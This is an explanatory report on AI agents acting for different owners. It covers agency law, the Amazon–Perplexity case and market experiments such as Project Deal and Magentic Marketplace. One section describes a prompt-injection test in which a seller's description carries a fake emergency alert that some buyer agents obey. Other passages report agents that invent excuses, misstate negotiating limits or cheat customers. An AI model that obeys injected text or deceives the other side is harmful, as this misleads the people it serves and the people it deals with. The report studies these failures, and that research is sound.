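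They worry that a long chain can leave nobody clearly responsible. Each agent may accept any instruction that looks normal and pass it on, so a small departure from the original request, such as a missing price limit, can go unnoticed along the whole chain. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. In the Lisbon trip, the travel firm would be a natural firebreak because it sees both the traveller's instructions and the wholesaler's offer.

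*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but reports no experiment, so it does not measure how many errors the checks would catch. The checks would also take time and money. On the invented figures above, a full set makes sense only if it costs less than about $18 per booking. For a $20 purchase, a refund policy would probably be cheaper.

### Who answers for the next agent in law

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It was written for human agents and companies. According to one of its comments, a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal, only an instrument of the person who uses it. On this view, the legal parties in the chain are the traveller, the travel firm, the wholesaler and the companies that supply the software.

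Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so. Actual authority can be implied, for example if the traveller knows that travel firms normally book through wholesalers. Apparent authority exists when something the traveller said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the travel firm had permission. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and the subagent owes duties to both the principal and the appointing agent.

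If the travel firm is the traveller's agent and the wholesaler is its subagent, the traveller can hold the travel firm responsible for the wholesaler's mistake. The travel firm then has to recover its loss from the wholesaler. If the travel firm signed a contract in the traveller's name without authority, it would normally be liable to the wholesaler as well.

But a wholesaler that sells its own rooms is probably a seller, not a subagent. Suppose it has a suitable room for $600 and offers only the one for $680. A subagent that hid the cheaper room might have broken its duty of loyalty, whereas a seller may generally offer what it likes. The travel firm may also be a seller if it resells rooms at its own price. The three agents could exchange the same messages whichever roles the firms have.

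A cancellation works differently in law and in software. A principal can revoke an agent's actual authority, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice. The agent's apparent authority can last longer, until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. A wholesaler that never heard about the cancellation may therefore still have a valid claim, even if the traveller's wallet has already blocked the payment.

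In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) consider how American law might apply to language-model agents. A person who chooses an unsuitable agent without reasonable care may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses other agents, they think negligent supervision is the more likely claim, because the person didn't make the later choices. A principal with enough control over another party can also be vicariously liable, which means liable for that party's wrongdoing without being at fault. Hiring an independent contractor does not usually create this liability. Gabison and Xian assume enough control in their analysis, but a traveller has almost none over a wholesaler's agent.

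Gabison and Xian also discuss treating AI agents as products. They doubt that a language-model agent can genuinely consent to an agency relationship, which requires both sides to agree. Under product liability, an injured person can sue any company in the supply chain, often without proving carelessness. One argument for product liability is that an agent's provider can usually prevent a defect at lower cost than the user can. One argument against it is that the provider can't foresee every use and would face risks it could not estimate. Gabison and Xian conclude that courts and legislators should first clarify who is liable by default, so that providers and users can divide the risk by contract.

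For the $350, contract law is likely to matter most, because American tort law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract. Negligent supervision and product liability would matter more if, say, the agents had booked a room with a faulty heater that injured the traveller. Gabison and Xian base their analysis on hypothetical cases and research into how models behave, so they describe possible claims rather than predict what courts will decide.

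### The user's permission and the platform's permission

Even a perfect mandate shows only that the traveller has agreed. The hotel's booking site may still refuse to deal with agents. The lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, is about permission from the site.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Customers let the Assistant log in to their Amazon accounts and shop for them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes Amazon's allegations that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service.

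On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep the Assistant out while the case continued. It found that Amazon had probably not authorised the access, and that the customers' permission did not change this. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put the order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

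On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because it decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, not because the customers' permission overrode Amazon's. According to Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to navigate. The customer's own computer communicates with Amazon. The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer was the one who accessed the site. This matches the Restatement's view of computer programs.

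The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. A footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where this leaves the customers, since Amazon might have claims against them if they are the ones who access the site. Cooley notes that the outcome could also differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website. The travel firm's agent probably runs on the firm's own servers, so the firm could get less protection from this ruling than Perplexity did.

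Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which agents enter their systems (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case is back before the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If that statement was about how the Assistant reaches Amazon's site, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the ruling depended on that point. By late September no court had ruled on the contract claims.

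Amazon has also used technical means, blocking Meta's AI assistant Muse after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Constantin quotes Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

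A platform can therefore refuse an agent that its customer has fully authorised. AP2's mandates wouldn't settle this dispute, because they prove the buyer's consent but leave the seller free to refuse. A purchase through a chain needs permission from both the principal and the platform, and either can withdraw it on its own.

### What an arrow in a diagram leaves out

Under most of the surveys' categories, the Lisbon booking looks like an ordinary hierarchy, in which each agent takes instructions from the one above and passes part of the job down. Arunkumar and colleagues would call it a chain. It has the same structure as a developer's lead agent delegating to an engineer agent, which delegates to a tester.

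If a company booked the same trip for an employee using three agents of its own, and one of them dropped the limit, the company would pay the extra $350 whichever agent was at fault. When the agents have different owners, the diagram doesn't change, but the loss can fall on the traveller, the travel firm or the wholesaler, and they need evidence they all accept to determine who bears it. The diagram also shows the wholesaler as a subordinate, although it may be a seller that profits from a higher price.

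Calling the whole system "multi-principal" would help, but it wouldn't distinguish hand-offs within a company from hand-offs between owners. For example, the travel firm's agent might ask another of the firm's agents to compare prices before contacting the wholesaler. The first hand-off stays inside the firm and needs no mandate, while the second goes to a different owner. It is therefore best to record ownership for each hand-off, along with whether the recipient works for the sender or sells to it.

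## Project Deal: one company's agents bargaining for 69 people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded unwanted belongings on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. The agents wrote classified ads and haggled with one another, and at the end the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. Like a team of coding agents, the agents all belonged to one operator, but each worked for a different person.

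### How the market worked

Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became that agent's standing instructions. Every agent had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, plus the value of what the person had sold and minus the value of what they had bought.

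The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat program. Software picked agents at random and let each one post an item, make an offer or close a deal, in ordinary language and with no set bargaining procedure. Once trading began, nobody could step in, and no agent checked with its person before buying. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

One volunteer, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent advertised for a bike, offered $55 for a colleague's ten-year-old folding bike, and settled at $65.

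Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest public model. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. This random assignment prevented keen hagglers from choosing Opus and making it look better than it was. Volunteers could watch Runs A and B, but they didn't know how the runs differed or which one was real. They filled in a survey about all four runs before Anthropic revealed that Run A was the real one.

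### What the stronger model was worth

In Run A, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Each deal had two parties, so the average person took part in about 5.4 deals. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
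| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

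The advantage was about 13% of the mean price of $20.05 for sellers and 12% for buyers. The mean is a fairer comparison than the median because a few expensive items account for much of an average gap. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, for example, and Haiku sold the same one for $35. Compared with the median price of $12, a gap of $2.68 is more than a fifth.

An earlier simulation also found that weaker agents got worse deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had agents built on now-old models bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. Sellers with weaker agents earned about 7–14% less than in a match between two strong agents, while buyers with weaker agents overpaid by only 1–2%. The buyers may have lost so little because both sides knew the retail price. A used folding bike has no such price to limit what a weak buyer pays.

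The 2.07 extra deals are harder to interpret. If an Opus agent and a Haiku agent both wanted the same snowboard and the Opus agent got it, one person gained a deal and another lost one, so the total number of deals stayed the same. Anthropic didn't run an all-Haiku market, so the experiment can't show whether Haiku agents would have traded just as much among themselves. Anthropic also warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

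### Whether people noticed

The volunteers rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Deals that favoured the buyer could cancel out deals that favoured the seller, so an average near 4 doesn't prove that the individual deals were fair.

People also ranked the bundles of goods their agents had bought and sold in the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. Anthropic says that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and that the same might happen in a real market.

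The evidence for this is weak. A 17–11 split is compatible with no preference (p = 0.345), but also with a fairly strong one. If 70% of people truly preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would produce a significant result only about half the time. However, the volunteers had more information than an ordinary customer, who sees one outcome and never learns what a better agent would have got.

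A couple of dollars may also matter less to people than getting something they want. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and this counts as a completed deal. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) described a more controlled sequel in which employees in six offices traded books through agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

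### Instructions to bargain hard

Some volunteers had told Claude to "negotiate hard", and others had asked it to be nice. Claude read the interviews and judged which people wanted an aggressive agent. Items from sellers who wanted one were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent didn't pay less.

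With 69 people, a modest effect of instructions could easily go undetected. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a much larger competition, in which entrants wrote the instructions for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The entrants were trying to win, so they probably put more thought into their wording than Project Deal's participants did when answering questions about used goods. For Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the model matters more than casual instructions, but not that instructions have no effect.

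The ban on human intervention may also have affected the bargaining. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents negotiating with and without their user present. When the user was present, agents opened with more aggressive offers, and the share of negotiations in which they presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit rose from 2.92% to 17.35%. One agent told the other side that a figure was "non-negotiable", although its user had described it as a target and not a minimum. These tactics rarely got the user a better deal. Agents whose users follow the haggling on a phone might therefore bargain harder than the volunteers' agents did.

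### Colleagues with little reason to cheat

The volunteers were colleagues, and their employer had given them the money. They had to hand over the goods in person, so anyone whose agent lied about a bike would have met the buyer at the exchange and probably again at work. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that companies' agents might have very different incentives. A simulated market of buyer and seller agents, such as Magentic Marketplace, is a safer place to test dishonest sellers.

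Even so, one agent made up an excuse. While arranging for its person to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it blamed a slow reply on being busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. This did no harm, but an agent that invented details about a bike's brakes could harm the buyer even if neither principal wanted to deceive anyone.

Of the 69 volunteers, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. If the people who dropped out were less happy with their results, the ratings are too high.

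All the agents also ran on models from one company, which sells both and charges more for Opus. A result that favours the more expensive model suits that company, although Zhu, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with other companies' models. Newer evidence suggests the differences between companies' models can be large. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with suppliers. Accepting a supplier's first quote would have kept 50% of the range available for bargaining. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81.1%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 kept 59.6%. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style.

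### Many principals in a closed system

Each agent acted for its own employee, even though Anthropic ran them all, so Project Deal was multi-principal, with 69 principals.

Project Deal was also a closed system. Employees could volunteer, but they could not bring their own agents. Anthropic built and ran all the agents and chose their models. If it had instead published the rules of the Slack channel and accepted agents that employees had built with any company's model, the market would have been open in the sense used here, with the same 69 people and the same conflicts over prices. A classification that recorded only the number of principals would put both markets in the same category.

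As with a coding team, one operator, Anthropic, had all the records, set the rules and could stop any agent. Buyers and sellers didn't need to verify each other's identity or ability to pay, because Anthropic knew everyone and promised that the trades would go through. The volunteers trusted Anthropic as a mediator, whereas the owner of a coding team trusts their own system. But Anthropic could not give the agents a common goal. Their incentives were mixed, because both sides could gain from a deal but every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer.

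An operator that runs both sides' agents can also give some principals weaker agents without their knowledge. In Runs B and C, Anthropic secretly decided who would have the weaker agent. This didn't harm the volunteers, because only Run A led to real trades. A commercial marketplace could do the same for profit, for example by giving sellers who pay a higher commission a better model than their buyers have.

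### When one side has the better agent

A developer might use Opus to plan a program and Haiku to write its simpler parts. The developer keeps the savings and also bears the consequences of any mistakes Haiku makes. In Project Deal, using both models moved money from one colleague to another.

None of the team classifications in the surveys discussed earlier records this difference. Bădică and colleagues come closest by distinguishing uniform from mixed models, but both the developer's team and Run B would count as mixed. To tell them apart, a classification would have to record which principal has which agent and how much better one agent is than the other at the task.

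Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe such gaps by whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. In Project Deal everyone had exactly one agent, so only quality varied. In their account, quality includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively an agent behaves. Haiku and Opus may have differed in several of these. The experiment can't separate their effects, but it did measure the combined effect by comparing prices for the same items when different models handled them. A marketplace could run a similar test on its own agents, though not easily on agents that belong to outsiders.

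*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites Anthropic's work among the early evidence that people with weaker agents lose out, and mentions two remedies that others have proposed. One is to provide a baseline service that gives everyone access to a decent agent. The other is to certify agents' abilities, so that people can have their agents deal only with others of similar ability.

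Matching agents by ability would prevent an Opus seller from outbargaining a Haiku buyer, but it would also shrink the market for both. A person with a Haiku agent could no longer buy the folding bike if its owner used Opus. Without an all-Haiku run, it is unclear whether the better prices would make up for the lost trades. A baseline service would avoid losing those trades, but it would have to keep improving as the best agents do, because the Haiku users lost money due to the gap between their agents and everyone else's.

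## Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market of buyer and seller agents

A simulated market lets researchers test dishonest sellers without the real losses that such a test would have caused in Project Deal. Microsoft released one as open-source software in October 2025. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and uses it to test how well language-model agents shop among hundreds of sellers.

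### How the market works

Each customer has an "assistant" agent and each business has a "service" agent. The agents communicate through a central server with three endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests. An agent uses one to register under a name and description, another to get the list of actions it can take in the market, and the third to carry out an action. Because agents request this list, an operator could add refunds or reviews without rewriting the agents.

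The marketplace allows five actions: searching for businesses, sending a text message, sending an order proposal, paying for a proposal and fetching new messages. Only customers' agents search and pay. A restaurant's agent answers questions and proposes orders, but it can't approach a customer who hasn't contacted it.

One invented customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches and gets a list of restaurant names and descriptions. It asks some restaurants about their menus and seating, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one.

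The researchers generated all the customers and businesses, with Mexican restaurants in one set and home-improvement contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300.

A customer's gain from a purchase, called utility, is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is what the customer would pay to have the need met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. Alice gains $12 if she pays $10 at a suitable restaurant and loses $10 if the restaurant turns out to have no live music. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

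This measure leaves out the businesses' profits and assigns no value to a meal without music. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the set-up as "not intended to be definitive".

### Longer lists and worse choices

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with three simple rules. One picks at random among businesses that sell the right items, another picks the cheapest of those, and the third picks at random among businesses that also have the right features. When agents wrote their own search queries and looked through pages of ten results, the proprietary models beat the first two rules. When a perfect search gave them the three best matches, some models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the best possible result.

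The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare fell for every model in the larger restaurant market, where the highest possible welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | Approximate welfare with 3 results | Approximate welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
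| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The 1,100 for GPT-5 comes from Microsoft's chart and matches the 44% fall in the paper, although Microsoft's text gives 1,400.

A longer list contains more businesses that don't suit the customer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that talking to those businesses fills up the model's context and makes the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor. With 100 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than 110 messages per customer and still did worse than GPT-4.1, which contacted only a few businesses. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

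### The first proposal usually wins

The buyer agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Across the models that completed purchases, agents chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

The models clearly favored the first proposal, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The reported shares are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, chose the first proposal 93.3% of the time and the third 6.7%, which would be 14 purchases against one. If one purchase had gone the other way, the 14-fold advantage would have been about sevenfold. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, the advantage was only 4.5-fold.

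It is also unclear how much quality the customers gave up, because Bansal and colleagues don't state whether the competing proposals in this test differed in price or quality. If the proposals were identical, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one. Welfare fell as lists got longer, which suggests that haste hurts customers, but that experiment doesn't separate the effects of haste from those of confusion.

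If customers' agents really favored the earliest proposals, businesses would have reason to spend money on faster replies. A marketplace could remove that incentive by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. Position in the list might then affect the agents' choices. In a separate test with three identical businesses, the leading models chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, picked the last restaurant 57.1% of the time.

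### False claims and hidden instructions

In another test, a business put manipulative text in its description. Some of it resembled dishonest advertising, such as a false Michelin listing, invented reviews or a warning about food poisoning at competing restaurants. Other text was a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material a model reads in the hope that it will obey. The stronger of the two injections imitated an emergency alert and accused named competitors of an E. coli outbreak and credit card fraud.

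The manipulative business could receive up to three payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but the fake emergency reduced the average number of payments to the honest restaurants to 1.6. With GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, the manipulative business often received every payment when it used prompt injection. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or reviews.

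The agents could not independently check a claim to a Michelin listing, because the market had no reviews, ratings or verified credentials. They could resist false claims only by ignoring all such claims, which would also hurt restaurants that had earned the listing.

### Market experiments from 2026

Three experiments from 2026 study problems that Magentic Marketplace leaves out: how prices settle, what happens when sellers know more than buyers, and which rules discourage fraud.

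*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with agents in place of people. It used a double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and a trade happens when two prices meet. Each of 11 buyers had a private maximum price, and each of 11 sellers had a private minimum. In theory, the price should settle at $2, with six trades per round producing a total gain of $7.50. By the fifth round, prices among Smith's human traders typically differed from $2 by about 7 cents.

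The researchers varied the model, using the same one for all 22 traders in a market. In the fifth round, prices typically differed from $2 by about 23 cents with GPT-5.4 mini, 31 cents with GPT-5.4 and 56 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, came closest to human behaviour and achieved up to 91% of the possible gain. GPT-5.4 achieved at most 67%, because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent until the round ended. A longer round might have allowed more trades, and the human figures come from a single session. Still, the result complicates the search for price-fixing, because some researchers treat high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion, and Struski and colleagues found similar behaviour where the agents may simply have been reluctant to trade.

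*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies services whose quality the buyer can't judge, such as car repairs. A driver may not know whether the car needs a $6 repair or a $2 one, so the mechanic can do the small repair when the car needs the large one, or do the small repair and charge for the large one. In each simulated market, four mechanics (the "experts") competed for four customers, and every agent ran on GPT-5.1.

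Erlei and Meub varied the rules, the experts' instructions, and whether customers could recognise an expert they had met before. When agents met only once and no rule protected customers, the customers stayed away from almost all experts. When a liability rule forced experts to solve the problem, all customers took part. Over 16 rounds, the experts cut their prices and nearly all customers joined even without liability, but whether the experts cheated depended on their instructions. The table shows the version with no protective rules and no way to recognise an expert, with human results from a 2011 experiment for comparison.

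| Experts | Did too little for a large problem | Charged for more than they did | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Agents with no stated goal | 100% | 62% | 47% |
| Agents told to maximise their own payoff | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| Agents told to care only about fairness | 2% | 4% | 89% |
| Agents told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 7% | 87% |

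Another rule required experts to charge for the repair they actually did. This should help customers who understand incentives, because an expert who charges $3 for the small repair and $7 for the large one earns $1 either way and has no reason to do the wrong one. With human traders, the rule raised the share of gains from 13% to 34%. With agents that had no stated goal, it lowered the share from 47% to 9%, because the customers' agents looked for low prices and ignored which repair was more profitable for the expert.

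*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of rules in an online shop where sellers could advertise a low-quality product as a high-quality one. Buyers could see sellers' past ratings under both sets of rules. One set also let sellers attach a warrant, a deposit they would lose if a buyer proved the advertisement false. Every agent ran on GPT-4o.

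An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller $4, and selling a low-quality one as high-quality earned $6. The deposit was $8, so a seller caught lying under a warrant lost $2 overall. If buyers challenge a fraction *q* of false warranted sales, lying earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average. This is less than $4 when *q* is above one quarter, so buyers don't have to check every purchase to make honesty more profitable.

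Warrants reduced false sales from 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' total gains almost doubled. When Lei and colleagues sent sellers messages about a price war, however, warrants made little difference (8.0 false sales, compared with 9.8 without them). Under two other kinds of financial pressure, warrants nearly eliminated false sales. Each condition had only five runs, and false sales varied widely between them.

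### What one laboratory can show about an open market

Magentic Marketplace's software could support an open system, since its registration endpoint takes a name and a description and accepts agents of any design. In the experiments, however, the researchers supplied all the agents, so the market was closed. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies by whether they were deliberately designed and by how easily their effects spread into the human economy. By these criteria, the Magentic Marketplace experiments were deliberate and sealed off, whereas Tomašev and colleagues expect real agent economies to emerge unplanned and to affect the human economy easily.

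The restaurant agents were also assigned to compete, because the restaurants had no real owners. Under the surveys' categories, the market would be centralised, competitive and conducted in natural language, and so would a staged debate with a judge.

How far this limits the findings depends on the question. Accepting the first proposal, choosing poorly from a long list and obeying a hidden instruction all come from how a customer's agent handles the text it receives. A real customer's agent running on the same model with similar instructions would probably make the same mistakes, whoever owned the restaurants. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not conflicting incentives, so one laboratory can study these losses.

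Neither the 100% nor the 2% from Erlei and Meub's market is an estimate of how much fraud an open market would have. One sentence of instructions moved their experts from nearly always cheating to almost never. In an open market, each seller writes its own agent's instructions, and the sellers who would gain most from cheating have the least reason to ask for fairness. Anthropic's finding that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions doesn't contradict Erlei and Meub's result, because it concerned how well agents bargained, not whether they cheated.

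Real owners also change their behaviour in response to results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a fixed set of manipulative texts, but a dishonest restaurant could keep rewriting its description until something worked. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their market learned from earlier rounds. The agents in Lei and colleagues' shop did learn, but the simulation had access to each product's true quality and could always collect the deposit. The operator of an open marketplace would have to inspect the product or decide between the buyer's and seller's accounts of it, and both sides would have to trust that decision.

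The market's customers were also simpler than real ones. Alice's assistant knows exactly what she wants and roughly what it should cost. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) notes that most of this research gives agents explicit limits, such as a budget, and tests whether they obey them. An experiment with fully specified customers can't show the effect of missing information, which held back the agents in Anthropic's book market.

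Using one model for every trader could also distort results. GPT-5.4's traders missed deals because they were all equally reluctant to accept a slightly worse price. In an open market, some agents would run on other models, and a few impatient ones might have been enough to start trading. Mixing models could also cause problems that no single-model experiment would show, as when Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents in Project Deal.

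A laboratory could relax several of these limits by inviting outsiders to enter their own agents and giving prizes for the most profitable ones. The large negotiation competition described earlier similarly let entrants write the instructions. In a simulated market, entrants could also choose their own models, copy successful tactics and try to deceive one another. The prizes would give them a stake in the outcome, though a much smaller one than that of a business whose income depends on the sale.

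## The Salesforce study of agents with different principals

In 2026, researchers at Salesforce and several universities tested agents in 488 simulated scenarios, ranging from legal assistants who share a client to a buyer and a seller who argue over a contract. The researchers set how far the agents' interests conflicted, so they could compare agents that want the same thing with agents that don't. How much the results show about separate ownership depends partly on what it means for two principals' interests to agree.

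### Aligned, mixed and opposed interests

Let *u*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *u*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) be the value of outcome *x* to two principals, A and B. Their interests are aligned if they rank the outcomes the same way, so that *u*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) > *u*<sub>A</sub>(*y*) exactly when *u*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) > *u*<sub>B</sub>(*y*). Their interests are opposed if B's ranking is the reverse of A's. In all other cases their interests are mixed, which usually means that they agree about some pairs of outcomes and disagree about others.

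For example, a buyer might value an item at $100 that costs the seller $60. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 60. Next-day delivery might be worth an extra $15 to the buyer and cost the seller an extra $5.

| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sale at $70 | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Sale at $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
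| Sale at $90 | $10 | $30 | $40 |
| Sale at $90 with next-day delivery | $25 | $25 | $50 |

Both sides prefer any price between $60 and $100 to no sale, but they disagree about which price, so their interests are mixed. If they had already committed to a sale and only had to settle the price, their interests would be opposed, because every dollar one side gained would come from the other. The incentive relation therefore depends on what the parties can still decide, as well as on who they are.

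The table also shows that two sides can agree to a deal when another would be better for both. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no other available outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The plain sale at $80 is not on it, because each side would gain $5 more from a sale at $90 with next-day delivery.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether the agents' objectives are the same, overlapping or completely opposed, and by whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete.

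Miscoordination is a failure between agents that have the same objective. In one experiment, two copies of GPT-3.5, an old model, were trained on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both were trying to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

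The paper defines conflict as any outcome in a mixed setting that is off the Pareto frontier, which is much broader than the everyday meaning. In the example sale, the parties would be in conflict if they walked away without a deal, but also if they amicably agreed on $80 and forgot to discuss delivery.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation. If two sellers with costs of $60 agree not to charge less than $95, they are cooperating at the buyer's expense. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found price-setting software raised margins at German petrol stations by 28% in markets with two competing sellers.

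Hammond and colleagues think agents are most likely to share an objective when a single principal deploys all of them. Separate principals can also agree almost completely, as when the owners of two self-driving cars both need to avoid a crash. But if the buyer and the seller disagree, two perfectly loyal agents will disagree too. A study of agents with different principals therefore has to measure both how the principals' incentives relate and how loyal each agent is to its own principal.

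Few tests of AI systems measure either. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, had a language model check 522 prominent benchmarks for features of work in organisations. One feature was incentives, meaning whether the parties' objectives were aligned, partly divergent or in conflict, and any rewards and penalties attached to them. Only 44 of the benchmarks (8%) built in incentives of any kind, and 27 of those included conflicting interests. The papers for only four of the 44 stated that the scoring covered how the AI dealt with the incentives.

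### How the study worked

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs of their scenarios. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated software environment with its own files, credentials, tools and network access. Each had a written brief on whom it worked for and what to keep private. Agents could list the other agents and their advertised abilities, send messages and wait for replies. A lead agent could file the final result. No agent could open another's files, so the separation did not depend on agents following instructions.

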